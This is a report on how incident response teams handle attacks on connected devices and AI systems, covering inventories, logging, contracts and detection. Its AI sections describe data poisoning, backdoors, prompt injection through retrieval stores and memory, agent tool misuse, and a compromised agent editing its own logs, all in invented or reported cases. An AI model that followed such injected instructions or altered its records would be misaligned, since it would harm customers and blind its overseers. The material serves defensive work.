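# How computer security response teams handle attacks on AI-enabled and IoT systems

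## What response teams do and how connected devices and AI systems differ from ordinary IT

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives reports of attacks on computer systems, works out what happened, limits the damage and coordinates the return to normal service. Many teams use the older name CERT, for computer emergency response team, which Carnegie Mellon University holds as a trademark. Response teams originally handled attacks on servers, networks and office computers. They now also handle attacks on Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are networked objects such as cameras, routers, sensors and controllers, usually with little memory and no screen. More recently, they have also had to handle attacks on AI-enabled systems, whose outputs or actions depend on a trained model.

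Jokić (2023), in *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)*, traces the first team to November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It infected an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the network. University researchers identified the cause within 24 hours, but cleanup took several weeks because administrators had to disconnect whole segments of the network and clean them completely before reconnecting them. Carnegie Mellon set up the first CERT in response. Two years later the new teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to coordinate their work, according to *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO. FIRST now lists 818 security teams, more than 600 of them CSIRTs, according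 to Infosecurity Europe's *Cybersecurity Structures 101*. Under FIRST's definition, a CSIRT must accept incident reports, analyse incidents, coordinate the parties involved, and help with mitigation and recovery. Other services, such as monitoring or hunting for vulnerabilities, are optional.

### Who responds, and for whom

The kind of response team depends largely on its constituents, the people or organisations it serves. A hospital's own CSIRT, for example, answers to the hospital's management and handles attacks on its ordinary computers, connected medical devices and perhaps a chatbot for appointments. Some such teams record the incident and give advice, as Jokić notes, while others lead the whole recovery and gather evidence for the police. These teams have no power to arrest suspects or bring charges.

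The hospital may also have a security operations centre (SOC), whose staff watch the network continuously, typically in shifts, and pass suspected incidents to the CSIRT. The two jobs overlap, which can cause confusion, and in a small organisation the same few people do both.

The national CSIRT sits above the hospital and serves a whole country or its critical sectors. TNO defines a team as national if it has a formal mandate, so either a government department or an independent body can run one. In a serious attack on critical infrastructure, a national CSIRT may only coordinate, or it may have the staff to take over the case. Either way, it is the technical point of contact for teams abroad.

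The maker of the hospital's infusion pumps should have a product security incident response team (PSIRT), which FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework* describes as the part of a company that finds, assesses and deals with vulnerabilities in what the company makes or sells. According to FIRST's *PSIRT Maturity Document*, a PSIRT handles threats and flaws in an organisation's products, while a CSIRT protects its infrastructure. With a mail server, the hospital's staff can do most of the work themselves once the supplier has issued an update. With a pump or a rented AI model, often only the supplier can see inside the product or change it, so the hospital needs the PSIRT's help to respond. FIRST also recognises the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where organisations exchange warnings. TF-CSIRT's *De-Facto Standards for CSIRTs and other security teams*, a page from the European forum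 of such teams, says that defining all these types helps governments and companies match capabilities to needs.

### The incident lifecycle, with a stolen password as the baseline

Many teams organise their work around Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025 and replaced a 2012 guide that divided the work into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could resolve most of them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the revision spreads incident response across six functions that organisations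 already perform to manage security risks: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

Suppose a thief obtains an employee's password and logs in to the company's mail server. Under Govern, management has already written down who may lock an account or take the server offline. Under Identify, an inventory lists the server, its administrator and the business processes that depend on it. Under Protect, the company requires most staff, but apparently not this employee, to use a second login factor, and it keeps backups.

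Detect begins when the SOC notices a login from a country where the employee has never worked, followed by a new rule that forwards her incoming mail to an outside address. The login is an event, a neutral term for anything observable on a system. An event becomes an incident once someone establishes that it actually or imminently threatens, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that it breaches law or security policy. In this case, a phone call to the employee, who is at her desk, is enough to establish that. Under Respond, the incident handler disables the account, ends its open sessions, saves the logs, and searches them for messages the attacker opened and for attempts on other accounts. Legal staff check whether the company must notify anyone. Under Recover, the administrator sets a new password and a second factor, deletes the forwarding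 rule and restores lost messages from backup.

Nelson and colleagues place improvement under Identify, separate from incident response, and want teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them. For example, a team that finds a login without a second authentication factor would refer the problem to the administrators that same afternoon.

Incident handlers need not be employees. A company may contract out its SOC, or rely on a cloud provider's own responders when the incident occurs in that provider's cloud. A provider can sometimes spot an attack sooner because it sees events across many customers, but its privileged access to all of their systems makes its own compromise a serious risk. The contract must specify what each party may do, including whether the provider may switch off a service without asking. These terms matter even more for connected devices and AI systems, because an outside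 company operates part of nearly all of them.

The third revision leaves out most step-by-step procedures, on the grounds that the details change too often and vary too much between technologies for one static publication to cover. A team responding to a hijacked camera or chatbot has to find those procedures elsewhere.

### The layers of an IoT deployment

IoT devices differ from ordinary IT in that they interact directly with the physical world. *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019) describes every IoT device as having at least one sensor, such as a thermometer or camera, or one actuator, such as a door lock, heating coil or robotic arm. These devices rarely work alone. NIST's slides for that project, *Considerations for Managing IoT Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks*, list the other devices, cloud services,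 mobile apps and people around them. Responders benefit from considering the device, local network, cloud service and phone app separately, because each requires different evidence and often help from a different company.

The main attack on the device itself is takeover. The attacker logs in with a factory-set password or exploits an unpatched flaw, then installs malicious software. The purpose is often to build a botnet, a group of infected devices that one operator controls remotely, such as Mirai in 2016. The operator can flood a target with traffic from these devices until it fails, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. An infected camera keeps filming, so its owner may not notice the attack.

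The main attack on the local network is interception. An attacker between a health monitor and its server can read the measurements or alter them in transit. *AI Security and Cyber Risk in IoT Systems* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2024) describes this among other risks. An infected device can also eavesdrop on other devices on the network or attack them directly.

The cloud service stores recordings and relays commands, usually for all of the manufacturer's customers. Its main danger is account takeover, because a stolen administrator login can give an attacker control of thousands of devices, none of which shows any sign of intrusion. Attackers target the phone app by stealing the user's login or exploiting flaws that let one customer's app send commands to another customer's device. Such a command looks exactly like one from the owner in the device's records.

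### The layers of an AI-enabled system

An AI-enabled system also has layers, but some of them consist of text and data that an attacker can change without breaking into anything. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores its input, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It also separates attacks during training from attacks on a system already in use.

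An attack on an AI system can begin during training. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes some of the training examples so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-recognition model with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and still admit anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses.

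An attacker with access to a model can change its parameters, the numbers set during training. NIST calls this model poisoning and finds it most prevalent in the supply chain, where a supplier's model may arrive with malicious code, and in federated learning, where many participants, often devices, each train on their own data and send updates to a central server. An evasion attack leaves the model intact but alters an input so that the model misreads it. Models have misread slightly modified stop signs as speed limit signs, and manipulated images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. Other attacks extract information, for instance by querying a model until its answers reveal whether a certain person's record was in the training data.

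Generative systems also have a prompt, the text the model works on. It usually combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and any material the system has fetched. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail.

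Many chatbots also search a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, before answering, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can edit a document in the store can change the chatbot's answers without changing the model. Such an edit is too a form of data poisoning, and the planted text may also contain an indirect prompt injection. Some assistants have a memory, which stores notes from one conversation for use in the next, and an injected instruction saved there can remain after that conversation ends.

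Tools are the functions a model can call, such as sending a message, querying a database or placing an order. An AI agent uses them to pursue a goal over several steps. The main attack here is tool misuse, in which injected text causes the agent to use a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. An attacker may also tamper with the calls or the responses. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks across all these layers into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. In its comparison with other catalogues, only Cisco's own gets full marks on all seven criteria, so the comparison is best read as a vendor's view of its competitors. Still, the number of entries suggests that no team can write a separate procedure for each.

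Sources differ on what counts as an incident. For a CSIRT, an AI security incident is an event in which someone without authority compromises, or nearly compromises, an AI system or something it controls. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) uses a wider term, "AI incident", for any unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards beyond what an organisation or society will tolerate. In one of its invented cases, there is no attacker. A provider adapts a model for a customer using wrongly labelled data, and the customer's system gives bad instructions to a business partner. The wider definition is useful in practice because responders often cannot tell sabotage from error on the first day. But their later duties, such as preserving evidence and calling the police, depend on which it was.

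### What a responder needs, and why it is missing

The stolen password was easy to handle because the mail server met six conditions. Connected devices and AI systems don't meet most of them, for different reasons.

| What the responder needs | Ordinary IT, such as a mail server | IoT device | AI-enabled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known owner | An administrator named in the inventory | Often unclear; staff outside the IT department may have installed it | Responsibility split between developer, provider and user |
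| Logs | Logins, sessions and changes | Few on the device; more on the router or in the maker's cloud | Often inputs and outputs only |
| A way to isolate | Disable one account or disconnect one machine | Block it on the network, perhaps stopping a physical function | Stop the whole service, unless its parts are separable |
| A patch | An update, installed centrally | Late, by hand, or never | Filters and retraining, which reduce the weakness |
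| A clean copy to restore | A backup from before the attack | The maker's original software, where available | Dated versions of model, documents and memory, if anyone kept them |
| Behaviour that repeats | The same input gives the same result | Mostly, though surroundings change | The same prompt may give a different answer |

Connected devices such as televisions, thermostats and coffee machines can end up with nobody responsible for them because organisations don't register them as computers. Boeckl and colleagues found that many organisations do not realise how many connected devices they already use. Users generally know when they have an AI chatbot, but responsibility for it is unclear because one company trained the model, a second adapted it and a third deployed it. In all three of the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical cases, the developer replies that its model is fine, and the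 user is left with a failure that nobody accepts responsibility for.

Connected devices keep few records because memory costs money and manufacturers compete on price. Radanliev and colleagues report a general assumption that cheap devices cannot be secured adequately, so the network has to protect them. Responders usually find the usable evidence in the network too. AI systems have ample storage, but their designers have more trouble deciding in advance what to record. Designers of ordinary software know which components will take part in a transaction, whereas an AI system may draw on different documents and outside services for each answer. If it records only the question and the reply, nobody can tell afterwards whether a false statement came from a tampered document, a faulty outside service or the model itself. Better telemetry, meaning the records a system produces about its own activity,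 would resolve much of that uncertainty. It would still not explain why the model gave one answer and not another, because the answer results from a calculation over a vast number of parameters that no log can translate into reasons.

Connected devices are hard to isolate because some of them act on the physical world. Disconnecting a ventilation controller may mean evacuating a building, a much wider disruption than the loss of one person's laptop. Boeckl and colleagues point out that safety and reliability requirements can conflict with standard security practice, and Nelson and colleagues want responders to weigh safety, privacy and operational risks in any decision during an incident. AI systems are hard to isolate because responders are used to isolating accounts, machines and network segments, and a poisoned document or corrupted memory is none of these. If responders cannot find the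 smallest faulty part, they shut down the whole system.

Patching fails for connected devices mostly for commercial and logistical reasons. The maker may have ended support or never provided a way to update the device, and where updates exist, staff may have to install them by hand on hundreds of devices of many different makes. For AI models the obstacle is technical. Susceptibility to evasion or prompt injection arises from how the model learned, so a programmer cannot remove it by correcting a faulty line of code, as they could in a mail server. According to NIST, the machine learning algorithms in wide use lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, many mitigations rest only on the observation that they appear to work, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what the popular ones can achieve.

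To restore an AI system reliably from a backup, the response team needs to know which part of the system was contaminated and when. Restoring last month's model does not fix a document that someone altered in the retrieval store, and last month's copy of the documents may already contain the alteration. With connected devices, the team may not know whether the original software is available in a form that the owner can install, or whether it still contains the flaw that let the attacker in.

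Results are harder to repeat because generative models normally choose each word partly at random. The AI Safety Institute also describes AI as updating itself and evolving during operation. That is true of some systems, but in many commercial products the model's parameters stay fixed between releases, while the documents, memory, tools and version served by the provider change. Investigators cannot avoid the randomness, but they can run the same prompt many times and count the results. If the team recorded the documents, memory, tools and version in use at the time, it can also reconstruct much of what happened.

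### Observability and controllability

The AI Safety Institute summarises these difficulties with two measures. Observability is the extent to which people can monitor the basis for an AI system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow in real time. Controllability is the extent to which they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour, preferably in one part of the system while the rest keeps running. The institute pairs observability with detection and analysis, and controllability with containment, eradication and recovery. It attributes these phases to the third revision of the NIST publication, but they come from the second. The pairing still applies because Nelson and colleagues map the old phases onto the new functions.

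Taking each measure as present or absent gives four combinations.

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal: the team sees the cause and stops only the affected part | Limited control: the team sees the anomaly but cannot intervene |
| **Unobservable** | Limited observation: the team can act but, without a cause, does too much | Unmanaged: the team can neither see nor act |

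The institute defines both measures for AI systems, but they also fit connected devices quite well. A controller might keep a pharmacy's cold store at the right temperature using settings from the manufacturer's cloud. The SOC sees it contact an unfamiliar address every minute. The team can observe the anomaly, but its control is limited because the cooling may fail and spoil the medicines if it cuts the connection. If the controller could hold its last temperature without a connection, the case would be closer to the ideal, and no improvement in monitoring would have the same effect. Even then, the team would know only that the device is contacting an unfamiliar address, not which program is responsible.

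The institute's chatbot example is a call centre assistant that answers from a store of frequently asked questions. An attacker plants an instruction in one entry, and the assistant begins telling customers that all returns are free. Return requests flood the warehouse, the developer and the provider both report nothing abnormal, and the company suspends the assistant without finding the cause. The institute labels this outcome unmanaged. By its own definitions it looks more like limited observation, since the company could still shut down the whole service, although it had no finer control. In the improved version, monitoring catches the suspicious edit and the system switches to a backup copy of the questions while the assistant stays in service.

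The disagreement over the label points to a weakness in the scheme. Observability and controllability are matters of degree, and the institute sets no threshold for either, so two competent teams could classify the same chatbot differently. The institute offers only invented cases as evidence, and no trial showing that better scores lead to shorter or less costly incidents. Teams can still use the scheme before buying a device or model, by asking what they would be able to see and what they could stop without stopping everything.

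### Devices that run models, and assistants that operate devices

Connected devices and AI systems increasingly overlap, since some devices contain a model or supply data to one. Radanliev and colleagues describe an AI-powered security camera whose input an attacker manipulates so that it overlooks an intruder. The camera would pass every test a responder would apply to a device, because its software is the maker's own, its password is safe and its traffic is normal. The evidence is in the images, which the camera may have discarded. An attack on the network can also look like a fault in the model, as when someone alters a health monitor's readings on their way to a diagnostic model and makes its prediction wrong. Radanliev and colleagues also raise the case of a city whose traffic signals follow a compromised algorithm, where the error affects traffic before anyone has reviewed it.

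In the other arrangement, an assistant or agent controls ordinary devices. Researchers have already made a home assistant misuse its owner's appliances using only a calendar invitation. The AI Safety Institute describes an industrial example, also hypothetical, in which an agent that plans production reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction. The agent starts a warehouse line in the middle of the night and ships goods that nobody ordered, and staff notice only after the shipment has left. The conveyor's records, if it keeps any, would show a valid command from an authorised account, and replacing the conveyor's software would not prevent a repeat. The team has to withdraw the agent's permission to start the line, and it needs the report the agent read to explain what happened.

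## Preparing: inventories, logs and the authority to act

Preparation starts with an inventory, because a response team can disconnect a hijacked camera only if it knows the camera exists. The inventory also shows the team which logs to collect, which clean copies to store, which suppliers need a contract and who must be reachable at night. Logging has to start before an incident, because the team can explain a chatbot's answer only from records kept at the time.

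### Finding the connected devices

Purchasing records miss devices that contractors installed or employees brought from home, so teams also search the network. In active probing, a scanner sends messages to every address and records which devices reply, or it asks devices to identify themselves, which many televisions and printers can do. This method misses devices that don't reply. In passive observation, a sensor records information that devices reveal in normal use, such as the network card's hardware address, the name a device gives when it joins the network and the internet domains it contacts.

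None of these traces identifies devices reliably on its own. In *What's on My Network?*, Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) tested them on 245 expert-labelled devices from traffic collected in more than 6,000 homes. The hardware address gave the right vendor for only 45 of 243 devices, because it often leads to the maker of the network chip instead. The devices' own announcements gave the right vendor for 23 of 72, and even the labels typed in by owners did so for only 17 of 51.

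Mahmood and colleagues then trained a small language model to combine all the traces. It identified the right vendor 98.7% of the time across 2,015 vendors, or 90.7% when rare vendors count as much as common ones. Larger language models had supplied the labels, which the researchers checked against experts' answers, so the score partly measures agreement between models. The traffic also came from homes, and *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026) warns that such results depend heavily on where the devices are. To know whether a newly announced flaw applies, a response team needs the exact model and software version as well as the vendor, and for many devices somebody still has to log in or check in person.

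A useful entry also gives the owner, the location, the date the maker's support ends, and what stops working if the team cuts the connection. Collecting all this takes a long time. The US government's budget office told 23 civilian agencies to list their connected devices by 30 September 2024, but FedScoop reported that December that only three had finished. *Internet of Things* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, recommended that nine agencies complete their lists. Six had done so by May 2026. Labor, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had not, and HHS was still considering how to do it. HHS had also reported a security waiver for connected devices, which it withdrew in June 2026 because the devices were no longer in use.

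A narrower order may work faster. In February 2026 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, directed federal agencies to deal with unsupported routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks. Agencies had three months to list these devices and have a year to remove those already out of support, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

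### What a device contains and whom it should talk to

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a piece of software. When researchers announce a flaw in a common library, the team can search its SBOMs to see which pumps and cameras contain it, without writing to every manufacturer. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out what an SBOM should record for every component, including its name, version, producer, licence and dependencies. This edition, published in July 2026, adds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so an investigator can compare a suspect component with the one the maker shipped.

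CISA reports that adoption of software bills of materials (SBOMs) is growing and that the tools are better than in 2021, but its document creates no new requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation but not to publish it, so a hospital that wants the SBOM should ask for it before buying.

Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) describes a device's traffic rather than its contents. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019) set out the standard, RFC 8520, for the Internet Engineering Task Force in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*. The standard builds on the fact that a device with one purpose needs few connections. A light bulb must reach the service that lets its owner's phone control it, but it has no reason to contact a news site or the refrigerator.

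When the bulb joins the network, it sends a web address. A program called the MUD manager, often part of the router, fetches the manufacturer's file from that address, checks its digital signature and turns it into rules. The router blocks any traffic to or from the bulb that the file does not list. Because manufacturers cannot know their customers' network addresses, the file can refer to classes such as "devices from the same manufacturer", which the manager translates into local addresses. A printer's file might let anyone print but allow only local computers to open its settings page. Lear and colleagues treat the file as a suggestion that the local administrator may overrule, and they say it never replaces patching. It may still be the best protection left for a device whose maker has stopped issuing patches.

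Seven years later, few organisations can rely on it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which most commercial manufacturers published no MUD files. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) still describes adoption as limited, mainly because an accurate file requires knowledge spread across a manufacturer's firmware, cloud and network teams. Owners can derive a profile from observed traffic, but one well-known tool needs four to six months of data. The profile may omit a connection that the device makes only when its main server fails, and if the device was already infected, the profile will also permit the attacker's traffic. Lotto and colleagues instead generate the file from source code, which helps manufacturers more than owners. They tested the method on three common network programs, not on a commercial device.

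A gap in the standard also lets a compromised device get looser rules by sending the address of a more permissive product's file, which the manager will accept because the file is genuine. Certificates would help, but Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues know of no available implementation that supports them (*FIDEM*, 2026). For now, a buyer can ask the manufacturer which domains and ports the device needs and write the rules by hand.

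### Listing the parts of an AI system

An inventory needs to list a chatbot's documents, memory and instructions separately, because an attacker can alter one without altering the others. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (October 2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is a detailed guide to this kind of preparation. CoSAI is an industry group with more than 40 partners, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The framework applies the NIST functions to five system designs, from a basic language model to an agent that searches documents. It covers logging, roles, evidence and communication, and includes six sample playbooks, each a written sequence of actions for one type of incident.

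The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a tested method. Four of its five case studies use attacks that researchers devised, and the fifth covers the Capital One breach, an attack on cloud infrastructure. The playbooks are written in CACAO, a format that security software can run, but several contain a "decision" step that is missing from the framework's own list of CACAO step types. A team would have to correct those playbooks before running them.

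CoSAI recommends listing models, datasets, prompts, data sources, connectors and tools, with an owner and a level of importance for each model in use. For the call centre assistant that promised free returns, the entry would give:

- the model's version and supplier, and the data used to adapt it
- the current standing instructions, and who last changed them
- the store of frequently asked questions, and everyone who can edit it
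- any memory that lasts between conversations
- each tool, the account it runs under and its limits, for example whether the assistant can issue a refund or only look up an order.

Tool permissions need particular care. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They separate the tools an agent could use from those it did use. A response team can get the first list from the inventory and the second from the logs. They also point out that Android apps often request more permissions than they need. If an agent has had permission to delete records for a year and has never used it, the owner can probably withdraw it before an attacker uses it.

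The G7 countries and CISA published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials in May 2026. The AI Safety Institute considers such lists useful for tracing where components came from, but notes that they do not detect prompt injection or a malfunctioning agent. A list also goes out of date quickly if staff edit the retrieval store every day, so the team needs dated versions of the inventory and a log of changes.

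### What the logs have to answer

CoSAI lists twelve attributes that an AI system should record. They would help an investigator answer questions about the free returns.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | When did the first wrong answer go out? |
| Identity | Which user or machine account made the request? |
| Prompt text | What exactly did the model receive? |
| Completion text | What exactly did it promise the customer? |
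| Model name and version | Which model produced the promise? |
| Retrieved documents | Which entries did it read first? |
| Tool calls | Did it only promise a return, or also issue a label? |
| Trace or session identifier | Which records in other systems belong to the same conversation? |
| Token usage (the amount of text in and out) | Was someone querying the system in bulk, perhaps to copy the model? |
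| Response time | Was someone overloading the service? |
| Confidence score | Was the model unusually unsure, or unusually sure of a manipulated input? |
| Drift metrics | Have inputs or answers changed over the past weeks? |

Responders can use the first eight to reconstruct a single conversation. The other four are mostly warning signs and are less dependable as evidence. Heavy use also slows responses, many commercial language models do not return a meaningful confidence score, and drift can only appear across many conversations.

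The list of twelve also omits the standing instructions, although CoSAI asks for versions of them elsewhere in the framework. For agents, Pustozerova and colleagues would add every read and write of memory, the messages between agents, the model's reasoning text, and the person or agent that delegated each task. They also want the log tamper-resistant, since a compromised agent may alter its own records. In practice, the agent should be able to add to the log but never edit or delete it, which usually means keeping the log on a separate system.

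Connected devices cannot supply a list like this, so response teams prepare for attacks on them mostly by keeping network records, especially the router's record of which device held which address at what time. Addresses change, and without that record, a team tracing an old connection to a criminal's server may find a printer at an address that belonged to a camera when the connection was made.

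### How much to store, and for how long

Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 interactions a day and each record takes 20 kB. That is 1 GB a day and 180 GB over 180 days, which fits on a laptop. If the system also saves 200 kB of text from retrieved documents with each interaction, that text adds 10 GB a day, or 1.8 TB over the same period.

A team can save space by storing each version of a document once and logging its hash. Logging only the document's name would not show what the system read if an attacker had since changed the entry back. If the store holds 5,000 documents of 40 kB, a full copy takes 200 MB, and 50 changed documents a day add 360 MB over 180 days, for a total of 560 MB. This method works only for documents that the organisation controls. An outside web page may change within an hour, so the system has to save the text it read. Pustozerova and colleagues apply the same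 rule to memory that an agent can rewrite, and want a full copy wherever there is no version number.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Customers type addresses, illnesses and complaints into chatbots, and data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) describes how Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT while debugging. An investigation found that they had exposed code over several sessions, and CoSAI uses the case to argue for keeping prompt histories. But those histories also contain a second copy of the code that someone could steal. Removing names and account numbers before storage reduces the danger but may erase the record of what an attacker extracted. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text briefly, under restricted access, and the other log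 fields for longer.

Some attacks last longer than the logs are kept. An attacker might plant a false note in an agent's memory on 10 January and use it only in September. If logs are kept for 180 days, the record of the planting is deleted in early July. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices a compromise built up in small steps. Amendments have deferred the requirements for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

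Keeping every conversation for years would be hard to justify, but it is easier to justify keeping records of changes to memory, documents, instructions and permissions. A hundred changes a day, at 20 kB each, take up less than 4 GB over five years. These records are the most likely to show when a slow attack began, and apart from those of memory changes, they contain little about customers.

### Clean copies

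For a connected device, the team needs copies of the manufacturer's software, its hash and the device's settings, stored where an attacker on the network cannot reach them. For an AI system, CoSAI recommends keeping secure backups of models and embeddings (the numerical form many retrieval stores use to index documents) and regularly testing that they can be restored. The team also needs dated copies of the AI system's standing instructions and documents.

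A companion CoSAI paper, which OASIS Open released with the framework, proposes digital signatures for models. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since its maker signed it. The signature is still valid if the maker trained the model on poisoned data, so later stages of the proposal add a record of where the model came from. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot keep a copy, but they can ask for a contract that gives them continued access to a fixed version.

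### What the provider holds and the contract should secure

CoSAI divides the duties between providers, who develop or host models or agents, and consumers, who are application developers and the organisations that use their applications. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness, the servers and the standard safeguards. Consumers control the prompts and the material that goes into them, filter the application's output, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

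The division is sensible in principle, but it makes the user responsible for detection, and the user sees less than the provider. The user can record what it sent and what came back. Often only the provider can tell which build of the model was running, what its hidden filters blocked, how it was trained, and whether other customers saw the same attack that day. Sometimes the provider lacks the evidence too. In the AI Safety Institute's invented case of the wrongly labelled data, the company that adapted the model had kept too few training logs, and the cause stayed unknown.

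The contract should therefore require the provider to create records as well as share them. The most valuable terms are probably a version identifier with every answer, notice before the provider changes or retires a model, and a duty to preserve logs as soon as the customer reports an incident. The duty to preserve logs needs a time limit in hours, because the provider may delete its logs on a schedule the customer has never seen. The contract should also specify how long the provider keeps logs by default and when it must report its own incidents to the customer.

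CoSAI points out that an ordinary help desk will not recognise "the model is giving inconsistent answers" as a possible attack. The customer needs a named security contact who can tell prompt injection from drift, and agreed response times for security events, separate from those for outages. Contracts for connected devices need similar terms, as well as a commitment from the maker to supply updates until a set date and a way to export records from the maker's cloud.

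A small company renting a model from a large provider will rarely get all of this. It can still log every request through its own gateway and prefer suppliers that offer fixed versions, but these steps won't give it the provider's internal records.

### Who may switch it off

CoSAI's framework includes an example table of who does what in an incident. For taking a model offline, the incident commander has the final authority and an AI or machine learning engineer carries out the shutdown. Legal and compliance staff give advice, and the communications team is told of the decision. CoSAI tells readers to adapt the table, and most will have to. The table omits the business owner, who knows which operations the shutdown would interrupt, and the SOC analyst, who may be the only person on duty at night. If the commander must consult a lawyer first, an overnight attack could continue until morning.

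One solution is to require more senior approval for larger steps. The analyst on duty might withdraw a single tool from an agent without asking anyone, while shutting down the whole assistant would need the commander or a named deputy. The same approach suits connected devices, but someone who understands the physical process has to help set the limits. For the pharmacy's cold store, a pharmacist should decide in advance how long the cooling may stop. The people on the list also need credentials that will work during an attack, because an engineer with permission to stop a model can't do so if their only login runs through the compromised system.

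### When nobody can say which model answered

Poor preparation often goes unnoticed until someone asks a simple question. Suppose a customer complains in April that a company's AI assistant promised her a free return on 3 March. The company has her transcript, but its log records only the model's product name, and the provider replaced the model behind that name on 5 March. When an investigator enters her question again, the new model gives the correct answer.

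That result has at least four explanations. The new model may resist an instruction that fooled the old one, someone may have removed the planted text from the store, the first answer may have been a chance error, or the transcript may be false. With the model version and the document hashes, the investigator could have asked the old model the same question a hundred times, with and without the suspect entry, if the contract kept that model available. Without those details, the company cannot tell whether it was attacked, and it cannot find the other customers who received the same promise.

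## Detecting attacks on connected devices

On an office laptop, a security program watches files and running software and reports anything suspicious to the SOC. Most connected devices have too little memory for such a program, their software varies from model to model, and the maker often prevents the owner from installing anything.

Some larger devices can run security software, but an attacker who controls the system software can turn it off. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (November 2026) described malicious software that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had built into Android TV boxes. The software, named XCPE, ran with system privileges and switched off the scanner that checks apps for malware, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). Responders therefore need evidence that the device cannot alter. They get it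 from the network, the cloud services the device uses, and outside organisations that see its traffic.

### What each source of evidence shows

A router or a separate sensor can record every connection a device makes, including the two addresses, the time, the amount of data and the port, a number that indicates which service the device is contacting. These records show when a camera is flooding a website or trying passwords at thousands of addresses. They rarely show what the device sent, because most traffic is encrypted. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a sensor at the internet gateway misses attacks between two devices inside the network. An internet provider sees even less, because the devices behind a home router usually share one public address.

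Login records can reveal a hijacked device that sends very little traffic. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes an investigation that started with a small amount of login activity and led to a compromised Zyxel device, which an alarm based on traffic volume would probably have missed. The customer agreed to a forensic analysis, and the investigators found the botnet operator's working directory and control server exposed on the internet.

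Logs of domain look-ups are also useful. Before a device contacts a named server, it asks a service called a resolver for the server's numerical address. This request reveals the name even if the device encrypts everything it sends afterwards, so a team can compare its look-up log with lists of domains used to control botnets. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the security company Infoblox, made this comparison for the company's business customers. In 2026, more than 65% of Infoblox's cloud customers looked up domains belonging to residential proxy services, which rent out other people's internet connections. About 25% looked up a domain of the Kimwolf botnet.

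Those percentages count organisations, so one with a single infected phone on its guest Wi-Fi counts the same as one with a thousand infected devices. A look-up may also come from an employee using a proxy service to collect web pages, and Sundvall and Brunsdon could not determine how much of the use was intentional. In January 2026 the number of customers looking up one proxy network's domain rose by 265% in a day, and none of the experts they asked knew why. A team that treated every look-up as an infection would have reported a large outbreak. Look-up logs also miss any device that contacts a fixed IP address or uses a resolver outside the organisation's control.

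A honeypot is a decoy device that a team sets up for attackers to find. A simple one imitates a camera's login page, while a more elaborate one runs the real camera's software. The European IRIS project has built decoys from digital twins, which are software copies of physical devices. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy, so it produces few false alarms. It can also capture the attacker's passwords and malware, which give the team indicators of compromise, meaning traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that suggest a successful attack elsewhere. But a honeypot only records attackers who come to it. It would have caught Mirai, which spread by scanning for devices with factory-set passwords, but not XCPE, which was already on devices when they were sold.

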